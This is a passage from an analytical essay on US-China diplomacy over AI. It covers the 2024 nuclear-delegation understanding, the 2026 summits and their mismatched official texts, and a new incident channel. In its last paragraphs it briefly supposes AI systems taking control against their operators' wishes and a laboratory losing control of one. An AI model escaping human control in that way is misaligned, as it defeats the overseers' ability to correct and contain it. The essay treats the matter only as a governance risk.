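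The November 2024 understanding is the firmest of these results, because both governments published it in nearly the same words. It is also very narrow, since it covers only what people choose to delegate to AI and not AI that takes control against their wishes. Neither country wanted to let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war, so neither gave up anything it valued. In the two-state model, the gain from breaking such an agreement is close to zero, so even a tiny risk is enough to sustain it.

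Official talks then stopped until 2026. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi agreed to restart them, American officials wanted at least one round devoted to AI before Xi came to Washington. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI became one item in a trade meeting between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Altman had told Fortune that an agreement between the two countries would need only a one-page document.

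The September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments did announce the dialogue and the incident channel. Their texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except in two details. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese version had "in November 2026". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. It said that both leaders had agreed to use this term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

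Trump's term "super intelligence" covers chatbots as well as machines that could overpower humanity. A reader who did not know this could assume that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would be about such machines, and so badly overestimate what the two governments had agreed to discuss.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more seriously. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described a much weaker rule, a ban on launching major military operations without a human. Xinhua reports only Xi's general call for human control. It does not mention a military agreement or whether the promised November exchange took place. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The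 two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The agreement may well exist, since friendly summit summaries often leave things out. But it cannot do much to encourage restraint until Beijing confirms it. American planners do not know whether Chinese commanders have received any instructions, and Chinese planners have heard two versions of the agreement from the same American official.

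### Whether either government thinks the other is afraid

There is very little public evidence that either government believes the other fears a loss of control.

On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the White House the same day, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump may have been describing what Chinese diplomats had told him in private or attributing his own view to Xi. Either way, he publicly presented Beijing as no more worried than he was.

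Vance had expressed the more usual American doubt in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. Asked whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous, Vance replied that he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans under the power of Chinese AI. He did not dismiss the danger, but he could not count on Beijing to respond to it as he would. In the two-state model, the same doubt about a rival makes two fearful states race.

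Trump's remarks to NBC in November come closest to acknowledging a shared concern. He said that he and Xi both had a strong interest in superintelligence, which could mean that they fear it or that they want to own it. Xi's appeals for joint action imply that he thinks Washington could be persuaded to cooperate, but they do not show that he thinks Washington is afraid. He has little reason to think so when Trump calls the danger a hoax.

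More talks could help, but each side has reasons to say little. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued the dialogue for what it could reveal about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, and if they said honestly what worries them about their own AI, they would be giving the Americans the kind of information they hoped to collect.

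The incident channel could produce better evidence than the speeches have of whether the two governments see a shared danger. A government that used it to report that one of its own laboratories had lost control of an AI system would be admitting a failure to its main rival, and it would have little reason to do that unless it thought the danger was shared.
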